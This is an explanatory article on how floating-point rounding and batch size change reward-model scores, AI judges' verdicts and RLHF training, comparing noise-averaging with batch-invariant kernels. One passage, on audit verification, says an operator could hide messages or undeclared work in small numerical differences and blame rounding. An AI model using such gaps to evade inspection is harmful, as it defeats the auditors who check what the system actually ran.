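# How rounding and batching change reward scores, AI judges' verdicts and RLHF training

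## How rounding and batching change a model's score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which predicts how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, adjusting a language model so that its responses score higher. An AI judge is a language model that grades a response or chooses between two. Both reward models and AI judges can give different results for the same text, even though the model has not changed.

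While timing two public reward models for *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) found that batching can change a response's score. They scored the same responses one at a time and then in batches of eight. On a CPU, the two sets of scores were bit-for-bit identical. On a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, they differed by up to 0.0016.

Score drift is the change in a model's score for the same input when only the batch size, number format, software or hardware changes. Researchers start from the same facts about how computers add, but disagree about what to do with drift. Some treat it as noise and average it out, some rebuild the arithmetic to eliminate it, and others ignore it unless two scores nearly tie.

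### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores a real number in a fixed number of bits, much as scientific notation keeps a fixed number of significant figures. One bit holds the sign, several hold an exponent that sets the scale, and the remaining fraction bits specify a value at that scale. FP32 uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, which halves the memory a model needs, but they divide the bits differently. BF16 keeps the wide range of FP32 but rounds more coarsely.

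The numbers a floating-point format can store are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next. With p fraction bits, the spacing between 2^e and 2^(e+1) is 2^(e−p).

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing between 4 and 8 | Spacing between 256 and 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.03125 | 2 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.0039 | 0.25 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000005 | 0.00003 |

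Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can change the result. For example, BF16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 is 256. But 256 + (1 + 1) is 258, because BF16 represents both 2 and 258 exactly.

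The order of addition can change a sum even when the numbers are small. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a sum just large enough to round the final result up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0, because each is small enough to be rounded away. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders here, but with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 the order changes the last bits in both formats. More fraction bits make the discrepancy smaller and rarer but don't eliminate it.

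The rounding error inside a single matrix product is usually far smaller than in the pure BF16 sum above. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a page in the manual of the software library behind many AI models, explains that products of 16-bit matrices normally accumulate their running totals in FP32. Some GPUs may round intermediate totals to 16 bits for speed, and the setting that permits this is on by default for BF16. Even with FP32 totals, the result is rounded to BF16 before the next layer uses it, and this repeats across the model's many layers.

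That last rounding step can enlarge a small difference or erase it. Suppose a reward model's exact score is near 5, where BF16 can store 5.0 and 5.03125 but nothing in between. If one order of addition yields 5.015 and another yields 5.016, the stored scores are 5.0 and 5.03125, because the midpoint falls between the two results. Rounding has made a difference of 0.001 about thirty times larger. Usually, both results fall on the same side of a midpoint and the difference disappears. Converting the final score to FP32 for display cannot restore what earlier layers have rounded away.

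Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found this pattern in the token scores of a small ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model scores every possible next token. They ran the same sequences alone and in a batch of 32, then measured how much the gap between the top two tokens' scores changed. In BF16, about half of the gaps did not change. The smallest nonzero change was 0.0625, the BF16 spacing for numbers between 8 and 16. In FP16 it was 0.0078, eight times smaller, as expected from FP16's three extra fraction bits.

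A calculation labelled "FP32" does not always use all 23 fraction bits. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode called TensorFloat-32, which speeds up FP32 products by using only the first 10 fraction bits of each input. Software settings determine whether it is on. This may matter for the reward-model result. Pulipaka and colleagues ran everything in FP32, yet the scores differed by 0.0016, which is thousands of FP32 steps for a score below 8. They attribute the gap to the order of addition, which fits the evidence, but the same change of order would produce a much larger gap in a reduced-precision mode.

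### Why the batch changes the order

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a long sum, often of several thousand products. The kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, has to divide these sums among the GPU's many cores.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes how a kernel usually divides a computation among a GPU's cores. The kernel cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes every sum in that tile from start to finish. Small batches make too few tiles to keep a large GPU busy. For example, an output of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, in tiles of 128 by 128, makes only 64. To avoid leaving cores idle, a library will often switch for such shapes to a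 kernel that splits each sum into parts, assigns the parts to different cores, and adds the partial totals at the end.

Dividing a sum differently among cores changes the order of addition, which can change the rounded result. For example, one core adding 256 + 1 + 1 + 1 from left to right in BF16 gets 256, because each addition rounds back to 256. Two cores with two numbers each get 256 and 2, which add up to 258. Neither result is right, since the exact sum, 259, would round to 260. Real kernels keep more precise running totals than this, but the same mechanism applies.

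Batch size can affect which instructions a kernel uses, as well as how it splits a sum. GPUs contain circuits called tensor cores that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction, and instructions for different block sizes may add in different orders internally. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually bypass the tensor cores. Attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, also involves long sums over the text. A kernel that splits a text of 1,000 tokens across four cores gives each core 250 of them, but if a bigger batch already keeps the cores busy, it may not split the text at all.

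According to its documentation, PyTorch does not guarantee that multiplying a batch of matrices and taking the first result gives exactly the same bits as multiplying the first pair alone.

A text's score can change with the shape of its batch and the text's position in it, but normally not with the content of the other texts. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested this at Amazon on text classifiers, models that sort a text into one of a few classes. Classifiers are closely related to reward models, since both produce their scores in a single pass. With the batch's shape held fixed, swapping the other texts left the target text's scores identical in every bit. Moving the target to another row of the batch changed its scores by about 0.00001 in FP32, because the kernel's order of addition depended on the row. Changing the batch size in BF16 had a much larger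 effect, shifting a probability by 56.7 percentage points in the worst case.

The shape, though, depends on how long the other responses in the batch are. Texts in a batch must share one length, so software pads the short ones with dummy tokens. Pulipaka and colleagues found that padding every batch to one fixed length cut the GPU's scoring speed to about a quarter of its speed on one response at a time, while batching responses of similar length raised the speed by roughly 35 per cent. Anyone who wants fast scoring therefore has a good reason to let the shape vary with the responses in each batch.

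Changing the shape of the input does not always cause drift. In the experiments of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the library used the same order of addition for all three. At a sequence length of 384, batches of 8 and 16 changed about 54 per cent of the steps, while a batch of 32 changed none. At a length of 512, batch size made no difference, so a developer who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that it never affected the model. The same operations on Apple's graphics hardware gave identical bits throughout. Batch dependence comes from choices that programmers made for speed, combined with the rounding error that no finite number format can avoid.

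### Server load and a thousand completions

For a long time, the usual explanation was that GPUs run thousands of threads at once and the threads finish in an unpredictable sequence, so the additions happen in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of a sum to thread scheduling.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes this account because, if thread timing set the order of the additions, the same computation would give different results each time. The lab multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and every result matched the first bit for bit. It then multiplied the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by a second matrix, and compared the result with the first row of the product of the two full matrices. The two should be mathematically equal, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is so large because the entries run from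 −1,000 to 1,000, so products of up to a million nearly cancel in the sum. Reward scores should not be expected to change by that much. But repeating the comparison on the same machine gives the same discrepancy, which would not happen if thread timing caused it.

Some kernels are unpredictable because they use atomic additions, where each core adds its share to a common total whenever it finishes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the forward pass of a language model, the computation that turns a text into scores, typically contains no atomic additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reaches nearly the same conclusion. It reports that software and input shapes fix the order of addition, and that the only true randomness in its experiments came from atomic additions in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as integers.

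Each computation is repeatable, so the variation comes from the server's traffic. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into batches. The batches are larger when the server is busy, and their size decides which kernels run. Given the same stream of requests in the same groups, the server would return the same results, but a single user controls only one of those requests and sees the output vary for no visible reason. At most, some CPU software has the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab says that CPU servers have it too, but the CPU scores of Pulipaka and colleagues did not depend on the batch.

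To see how much this matters for generated text, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, for 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, so in theory it should have written the same text every time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which give an input the same result bit for bit regardless of what else is in the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

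This test used one prompt on one model and examined generated text rather than reward scores. It is still a strong test of the diagnosis, because replacing the kernels removed the variation completely. It also shows how a tiny error grows. A difference in the last bits of a score has no effect on the text until two tokens nearly tie. Then it changes the chosen token, and the model generates every later token from a different text. Yuan and colleagues give an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same question, the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 per cent, and the model wrote "have".

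### Where scores enter training

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, instead of scoring possible next tokens, returns a single number for the whole response. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which people preferred one. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into the probability that a person prefers A:

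P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the margin, the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a margin of 1 gives 73 per cent. For scores between 4 and 8, one BF16 step is 0.03125, and a margin of that size gives 50.8 per cent. A drift of one step therefore barely changes the probability, but it can reverse a label, which records only which score is higher. This happens when the drift exceeds the margin in the wrong direction. Coarse rounding can also create ties. For example, exact scores of 5.002 and 5.012 both round to 5.0 in BF16.

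A developer gives an AI judge the prompt, one or two responses and some instructions, and the judge generates a grade or the letter of the better response. Some developers read only the scores of the two possible answer tokens, which makes the judge behave much like a reward model. Others let the judge write out its reasons first. A small numerical difference can then change one word in the reasoning, which can lead to a different argument and perhaps a different verdict. An error can't grow this way in a reward model, because it scores a response without generating text.

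Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to earn high reward scores. Nearly every step of RLHF uses scores for a different purpose.

1. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Where developers let a judge do this work, its verdict becomes the preference label.
2. A training program fits the reward model to the labels. It puts both scores of each pair into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the recorded choice more probable.
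3. The language model under training, the policy, writes responses to new prompts. The program that runs it here, the sampler, picks each token according to the token scores.
4. The reward model scores every response. The update has to wait until it has finished.
5. A program converts the scores into advantages, the numbers that say how strongly the update should favour or disfavour each response.
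6. A further program, the trainer, computes the probability of each token again and changes the policy's weights. It often compares its own probabilities with the sampler's, although the two programs may use different kernels.
7. Developers compare versions of the finished model, frequently with a judge or a reward model, and keep the one that ranks highest.

In step 5 many developers now use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the advantage of response i is usually

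advantage(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A response therefore earns credit for scoring higher than the other responses to the same prompt, whatever the absolute level of the scores. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, an equal shift in all scores would cancel out. But rounding to a coarse grid shifts scores unevenly, changing one response's score and not another's, so its effect does not cancel.

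### Other reasons why a score changes

Many things other than rounding change a score or a verdict, and some have much larger effects. The most familiar is random sampling. At a temperature above 0, a judge picks its tokens at random, so it will sometimes contradict itself even on perfect hardware. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes the picks repeatable but doesn't change the rounding. A reward model that returns its score directly doesn't sample, so sampling can't explain a change in its score.

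*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may put a new version of a model behind an old name without announcing it. If a commercially hosted judge's verdicts shift between March and June, a user cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the model, the kernels or the hardware changed.

Faults in preparing the text are more misleading because they too can depend on the batch. Kasa and colleagues separate numerical causes, where the model computes the same input differently, from structural ones, where the input itself changes. The main structural cause they found was padding. Some older models learn a separate adjustment for each position in the text. If the software pads on the left and counts positions from the edge of the batch, a longer text in the batch shifts every real token in a shorter one to a higher position. Among their GPT-2 classifiers, this changed the label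 in about one in five comparisons, at both wide and narrow margins. Counting positions from the first real token removed the effect. In FP32, by contrast, changing only the batch size altered no label in 226,104 comparisons.

Truncation can cause similar errors. If one program cuts texts at 2,048 tokens and another at 4,096, the first can remove the end of a long response that the second keeps whole, and the reward model then scores an unfinished answer. Scores can also differ when one program adds the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and another omits it or adds it twice. Higher precision will not fix either problem, because neither comes from floating-point arithmetic.

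Some systems that compress a model's numbers to 8-bit integers choose a new scale for each batch, based on the largest values in it. A text's result can then depend on the content of the other texts in its batch. Kasa and colleagues found that about 3.7 per cent of labels changed in their most exposed type of classifier, at a batch size of 256, when only the neighbouring texts changed. Fixing the scale in advance prevented this.

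A developer can tell most of these causes apart with a few comparisons, starting with running the identical batch twice. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this before every measurement and found no changed tokens, a control they needed before they could attribute any change to the batch. If the repeat differs, the likely causes are sampling, atomic additions or a changed model. If it agrees, the developer can check that the token numbers, positions and padding mask of the real text match in both settings, and only then vary the batch size alone. Scoring on a CPU can also help. Pulipaka and colleagues found that their CPU scores were identical with and without batching, so they could rule out a padding fault and attribute the GPU's difference of 0.0016 to rounding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that holding the batch shape constant does not guarantee exact repetition, because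 scheduling choices, precision settings and a new version of the serving software can each change the arithmetic.

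## The view that the drift is ordinary measurement noise

When a developer traces a change in scores to rounding, the easiest response is to treat it as measurement error, like the scatter in repeated readings from a laboratory balance. On this view, the drift is small, it raises scores about as often as it lowers them, and other sources of variation are much larger. Developers should therefore estimate its size, report it with their results and average over it.

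### Small errors among larger ones

Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026) took this view in *Factorized Context Attention*, which tests a method for reading very long texts. They gave Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, 225 multiple-choice questions about novels and compared its scores for the answer options when it processed passages one at a time and in batches of eight. The median change was 0.25, or two BF16 steps at that scale, and the largest was 1.75. Only five or six answers changed, depending on how the researchers read the answer from the scores. The changes went in both directions, so the number of correct answers never changed by more than three. The researchers treat any difference that small as the "noise floor" of BF16 inference.

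Three questions in the full set of 229 amount to about 1.3 percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Eltahir and colleagues estimate their method's gain over a single pass through the whole text at 14 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

Longer answers give rounding more chances to change a word. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared runs that scored the same prompt on the same questions. On short classification tasks, at most 1.5 per cent of answers changed between right and wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the model solves in writing, up to 9.8 per cent changed, but accuracy stayed between 61.0 and 64.3 per cent because most of the changes cancelled out.

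Changing the prompt or model can distort results far more than rounding or batching does. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a re-evaluation of research that used language models to label data. When the model and prompt varied, 31 per cent of the hypotheses tested yielded incorrect conclusions. The usual confidence intervals omit this variation because they cover only repeated sampling at identical settings. Someone with a limited budget may well learn more from trying a second prompt than from eliminating small rounding differences in a score.

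### Several items in one prompt

Judges that grade many items in one prompt show how large an effect unrelated to rounding can be. To save money, developers often list 25 comments or exam answers together and ask for 25 verdicts. They call this batching too, but it changes the judge's input, whereas a GPU batch keeps the texts separate and can change only the arithmetic. When a judge given such a list writes its twelfth verdict, it has already read the other 24 items and its own first eleven verdicts.

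In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social media comments, grading short science answers, and predicting the star rating of a review. The models judged every item alone and in prompts of 25 items, using three random groupings, all at temperature 0. For comparison, Xie and Alanwar also renamed the items' labels, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in a GPU batch. Only the last change leaves the input untouched, so it measures the effect of rounding alone.

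The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed, as a range across the five models.

| What changed | Harm and science answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPU batching only | 0.5–2.1 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Labels of the items | 1.6–6.0 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 4.2–8.4 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Order of the items in the prompt | 10.2–20.6 | 2.7–4.0 |
| Random division into prompts | 10.8–21.9 | 3.1–4.0 |

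Dividing the answers into new random batches changed roughly 8 to 24 times as many decisions on harm and science answers as rounding did. Qwen3-4B marked one correct science answer as correct, with a probability of 0.97, when it judged the answer alone, but as only partly correct in two of three random batches. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, still changed 6 to 15 per cent of their decisions.

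Rounding has the smallest effect in the table, as the noise view predicts. Agreement with human labels, measured by AUROC (the chance that a random positive item outranks a random negative one), changed by only −0.033 to +0.010, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed all the changed verdicts. But averaging did not remove the effect of batching. When Xie and Alanwar had the models grade each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, 52 to 60 per cent of the flips caused by dividing the items into different batches remained. Even the majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4 to 17.8 per cent of items, because the other items in a batch shift some verdicts consistently. Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per prompt for ambiguous items.

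### What averaging removes

The case for averaging rests on how errors combine in a mean. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark result into data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from the different answers a model gives to the same question. Drift belongs to the second part. Separating it from random sampling gives, for independent errors,

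variance of the mean ≈ V(items)/n + V(sampling)/(n × r) + V(drift)/(n × s)

Here n is the number of items, r is the number of answers per item, and s is the number of orders of addition, with each item's answers spread evenly across them. Each V is the variance that one source adds to a single item's score. The sampling term is zero for a reward model that scores a fixed response.

Suppose reward scores vary between items with a standard deviation of 1, and drift has a standard deviation of 0.03, about one BF16 step for a score between 4 and 8. If 1,000 items are scored once each, the choice of items gives the mean a standard error of 0.032, while drift alone would give 0.00095. Because variances add, drift raises the total standard error by less than 0.05%. If only the mean mattered, eliminating drift would not be worth the effort.

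Drift matters more when comparing two models, because a good design removes much of the other noise. If both models answer the same questions, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With separate error bars for each model, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. On a different benchmark, GSM8K, scores from runs with the same prompt spanned 3.3 points. Drift of that size can matter in a comparison that uses these methods, even though it is well below the 11-point threshold.

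Repeating a run is the standard way to estimate such noise. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, ran two sets of questions about compass directions up to 30 times on six models. They recommend publishing the mean score with a prediction interval, the range in which the mean of a future set of runs should fall:

mean ± t × SD × √(1/k + 1/k′)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores from the k runs already done, k′ is the number of future runs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. At temperature 0 with a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three runs to get an interval no wider than one percentage point.

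This procedure fails for drift if every run uses the same batches. The rounding error then repeats exactly, so extra runs increase r while s stays at 1. When Eltahir and colleagues repeated a batch of eight on 11 of their questions, every score came out the same. Ten such runs would have a standard deviation and a prediction interval width of zero, and their mean would contain the same rounding error as the first run. In Blackwell and colleagues' experiments, a Llama 3 model on a local computer gave identical results whenever they fixed the seed. They suggest that the model was predictable because it ran without distributed processing. Thinking Machines Lab found that batch size drives the variation, so a likely reason is that the local machine processed each question in the same shape every time.

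To average over drift, a developer has to vary the batches deliberately by shuffling the items between runs, using several batch sizes, and scoring some items alone. Different batch sizes don't always produce different errors. Averaging over the three sizes that gave Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty the same statistics would probably have removed none of the drift. Repeated calls to a busy commercial server do vary the batch shape, but how often each shape occurs depends on the traffic. Caching a single score also prevents averaging. The runs in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* scored each pair of prompt and question once and stored the result, so every later comparison within a run reused the same error.

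Repeating a measurement doesn't remove an error that every repetition shares. Blackwell and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 100 questions 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's, and the means were 0.833 and 0.840, a statistically significant difference. The two services used different message formats, so rounding may not have caused the difference. Still, more runs on either service would only have made the estimate of that service's own mean more precise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar limit for judges: disagreement between them adds an error that more benchmark items don't reduce. In the formula above, the drift term shrinks as n grows only if different items have independent errors. If one batch shape lowers every score slightly, adding items doesn't reduce that shared error.

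Averaging is also much less effective for individual decisions than for means. Xie and Alanwar derive how often a small random disturbance changes a yes-or-no decision, assuming normally distributed scores. If the disturbance supplies a share D of the scores' variance and the threshold lies at the median, then

share of decisions that change ≈ √(2D)/π

A disturbance that supplies 1 per cent of the variance in scores changes 4.5 per cent of decisions, and one that supplies only about 0.05 per cent still changes 1 per cent. The formula behind these figures was derived for the effect of neighbouring items, but it also applies to drift to the extent that drift behaves like random noise. Rounding can therefore have a negligible effect on a list of scores and still change one verdict in a hundred. Averaging each score over M independent scorings divides the disturbance's variance by M but the number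 of changed decisions only by √M. Cutting the changed decisions to a tenth thus takes about 100 scorings of every item, which is a lot of computation for a preference label.

### Whether rounding errors have a direction

Thinking Machines Lab reported that removing numerical differences made a reinforcement learning run more stable. Sceptics who regard the drift as noise find it hard to see how such small errors in random directions could change the overall effect of a gradient update, the adjustment to the model's weights that a trainer computes from many responses at once. If the errors of 10,000 tokens are independent and centred on zero, averaging makes the typical error a hundred times smaller but preserves the part of the gradient that the tokens share. These sceptics can still accept that many random errors, accumulated over a long run, might make the policy less stable.

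This view is weakest in assuming that the errors are centred on zero. Rounding to the nearest available number isn't biased up or down for random data, but model data has patterns, which can push the errors in one direction. In the earlier example of adding 1 to 256 in BF16, every error was downward.

Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced a real training failure to such a bias. Developers had reported for over two years that GPT-2, a small language model, could suddenly break down after several thousand training steps with BF16 and flash attention, a fast method of computing attention. Qiu and Yao recorded the sequence of training data from one failed run and replayed it, changing one part of the computation at a time. The failure came from the attention output in the model's second layer. Training stayed stable when they computed only that output in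 FP32.

In the steps before the breakdown, the rounding error in one term of the gradient, summed over the tokens, was consistently positive. It also pushed the weights in nearly the same direction at each step, so the errors accumulated until the loss exploded. A small change to flash attention that reduced the bias prevented the failure. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) reports a second case, in a newer version of flash attention, where the damage appeared late in training and without obvious warning. The paper's fix matched the final loss of FP32 attention with 4.7 per cent overhead.

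Neither training failure involved RLHF or a change of batch size. Qiu and Yao's runs failed even when they stopped dividing the attention computation into blocks, so the order of addition was not the cause. Eltahir and colleagues saw flips in both directions between batch sizes, which favours the view that this drift is noise, though they counted only a handful. But the two training failures refute the general argument that rounding errors are harmless because they are small and numerous. A bias of this kind can be present in every batch shape, in which case averaging over shapes does not remove it.

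### Fixed arithmetic and random sampling

*Stochastic CHAOS* goes further than the noise view and argues that variation is information worth keeping. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and deterministic output shows only one of them. This matters most for safety, since a dangerous response that appears once in a thousand samples may never appear at temperature 0. The paper recommends that developers aim for a stable distribution of answers instead of bit-identical outputs.

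Its experiments compare one answer at temperature 0 with the majority of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. In these experiments, 17 models answered original and reworded questions from four language-understanding tasks. Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 79 to 82 per cent of its accuracy on the originals with the single answer, and 85 to 91 per cent with the majority vote. This is a good reason to sample more than once, but it isn't evidence against reproducible arithmetic, because the experiments compared two ways of choosing tokens and did not test reproducible kernels.

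Rounding is also a poor way to explore a model's range of answers, because it reveals alternatives only when the top tokens are nearly tied, and how often those alternatives appear depends on the batches. The 8 completions in 1,000 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" don't mean that the model gave those words a probability of 0.8 per cent. At temperature 0, a token that always had a probability of 30 per cent would never appear if another always had 60 per cent.

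A developer can make the arithmetic reproducible and still sample at random. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang, a program for running language models, adds a random number to each token's score and chooses the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of choosing each token equal to its probability under the model. SGLang computes them from a seed attached to the request, so the same input and seed always give the same answer, while a new seed can give a different one. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself accepts bitwise reproducibility for debugging, regression tests and some reinforcement learning. With seeded sampling, a safety tester can draw a thousand answers from a thousand seeds and then reproduce any dangerous answer exactly.

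## The view that the arithmetic should be fixed: batch-invariant computation

Other developers would rather remove the drift than average it out, so that a response gets the same score, down to the last bit, however busy the server is. In an article for Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He rejects as "defeatism" the habit of dismissing small numerical differences because language models are probabilistic anyway, or of raising a failing test's tolerance until it passes.

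### The case for identical bits

Expected rounding differences can hide faults in batching code. Suppose a developer checks new code by scoring 1,000 responses alone and again in batches. If rounding can move a score by 0.03, the check has to tolerate differences of that size, and it will miss a padding fault that moves scores by 0.02. With batch-invariant arithmetic, the tolerance can be zero, so any difference indicates a fault. The padding fault that Kasa and colleagues found was large enough to be hard to miss, but one a tenth as large would be easy to mistake for rounding.

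*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of how language models store intermediate results, describes one such search for a cause. On Nvidia's GH200 chips, a rerun of the same BF16 computation matched the original at only 30 per cent of text positions, an exception to the rule that a forward pass repeats exactly. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The researchers traced the difference to the attention routine in cuDNN, an Nvidia library. With that routine switched off, reruns matched at every position and the model generated text just as fast. The study's main results did not change, but the researchers could not have known that before they found the fault.

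In the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek says it built batch-invariant kernels partly to make debugging easier. When the loss suddenly jumps during training, engineers who can repeat the same steps exactly are more likely to find the numerical cause or the faulty hardware. DeepSeek also wanted training and serving to produce the same bits.

Auditors also need exactly reproducible results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* considers an operator who claims to have run a certain computation and an inspector who reruns part of it to check. If the inspector must accept approximate matches, the operator can hide messages in the small differences, or run undeclared work beside the declared work, and blame rounding. In the paper's solution, the operator records the batch size of every forward pass and the inspector repeats the computation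 in the same shape, so they don't need batch-invariant kernels.

Such a replay is enough to verify an old score, but it doesn't make a comparison between two responses fair. The reward model may have scored them in batches of different sizes, and a faithful replay reproduces both rounding errors. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem and argues that the open question is which parts of a system need it for a given governance purpose.

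In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) extend the case to judges, arguing that comparisons between models become unreliable if a judge can grade the same answer differently. Bitwise-identical results would make the grades consistent, but not more accurate. A batch-invariant reward model that stores its scores in BF16 will still score some close responses as ties every time. If rounding errors lean in one direction, as in the GPT-2 failure that Qiu and Yao traced, a fixed order of addition can preserve the bias.

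### One order of addition for every batch size

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains batch-invariant kernels using a sum of four numbers. For a single text, an ordinary kernel splits the sum across two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). For a batch of four, it computes ((a + b) + c) + d on one core. A batch-invariant kernel can use any order, provided it is the same for every batch size. It could always split the sum, although this saves no time with four texts, or never split it, although this leaves a core idle with one text.

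Nearly all language models and reward models are transformers, networks that alternate attention with simpler layers. Many steps in a transformer change each number separately, so the order of addition doesn't affect them. Thinking Machines Lab identifies RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention as three operations that do add numbers together.

RMSNorm (root mean square normalisation) keeps the numbers that represent a token at a steady scale. If those numbers are x₁ to x_d, the operation is

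output_i = w_i × x_i / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

where the w_i are weights that the model learned in training. Only the sum of squares depends on the order of addition. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token's whole row of numbers to one core, which adds the squares from start to finish. On a GPU with 100 cores, 200 rows mean two rows for each core, one after the other, and 2,000 rows mean 20. No row's sum changes. With only 10 rows, 90 cores sit idle. An ordinary kernel would now split each row among several cores, which changes the order. Thinking Machines Lab suggests accepting the idle cores, since such a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

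For matrix multiplication, the simplest batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one tensor core instruction for all shapes. Each core computes every sum in its tile from start to finish. If the batch is too small to fill a tile, the kernel pads it instead of switching to a smaller instruction. This wastes work on small batches, but a language model's weight matrices are usually wide enough to provide many tiles even then.

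DeepSeek had to replace cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, with its own library. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that cuBLAS selects a kernel from the dimensions of the problem by a closed set of rules, so the arithmetic changes with the batch. DeepSeek also stopped splitting sums in most cases. One multiplication in V4 has only 24 outputs, too few to occupy a GPU when the batch is small, so the engineers kept the split there. They store each part's total separately, then add the totals in a set order. The last layer of a reward model is a more extreme case, with a single output. DeepSeek's method should work for it too, provided that the number of parts doesn't change with the batch.

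### Attention and the 1,000-entry example

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because, for each token, it sums over stored entries from the earlier tokens, and servers often process a text in pieces. For example, a server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse the entries of a prompt it has already processed. The token's result has to be the same in all these cases.

An ordinary kernel summing 1,000 entries divides them evenly among the available cores. Four cores get 250 entries each, and the boundaries shift as the load changes the number of available cores. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece. With a size of 256, the 1,000 entries always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Whether four cores take one piece each or one core works through all four, the kernel computes the same four partial results and combines them in the same order.

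Using pieces of a fixed size keeps the boundaries in the same places, while always using four pieces can move them. Suppose the server reads all 1,000 tokens at once on Monday, but on Tuesday reads the first 600 before the rest. With four equal pieces, the boundaries before token 600 are at 250 and 500 on Monday, and at 150, 300 and 450 on Tuesday. With pieces of 256 tokens, they are at 256 and 512 on both days, so token 600 always gets pieces of 256, 256 and 88.

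The kernel must also treat old and new entries as one sequence. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel works in blocks of 32, with 80 entries already stored and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it handles them as one sequence, the 128 entries fill exactly four blocks. The lab solves this by writing the new entries into the store before attention begins.

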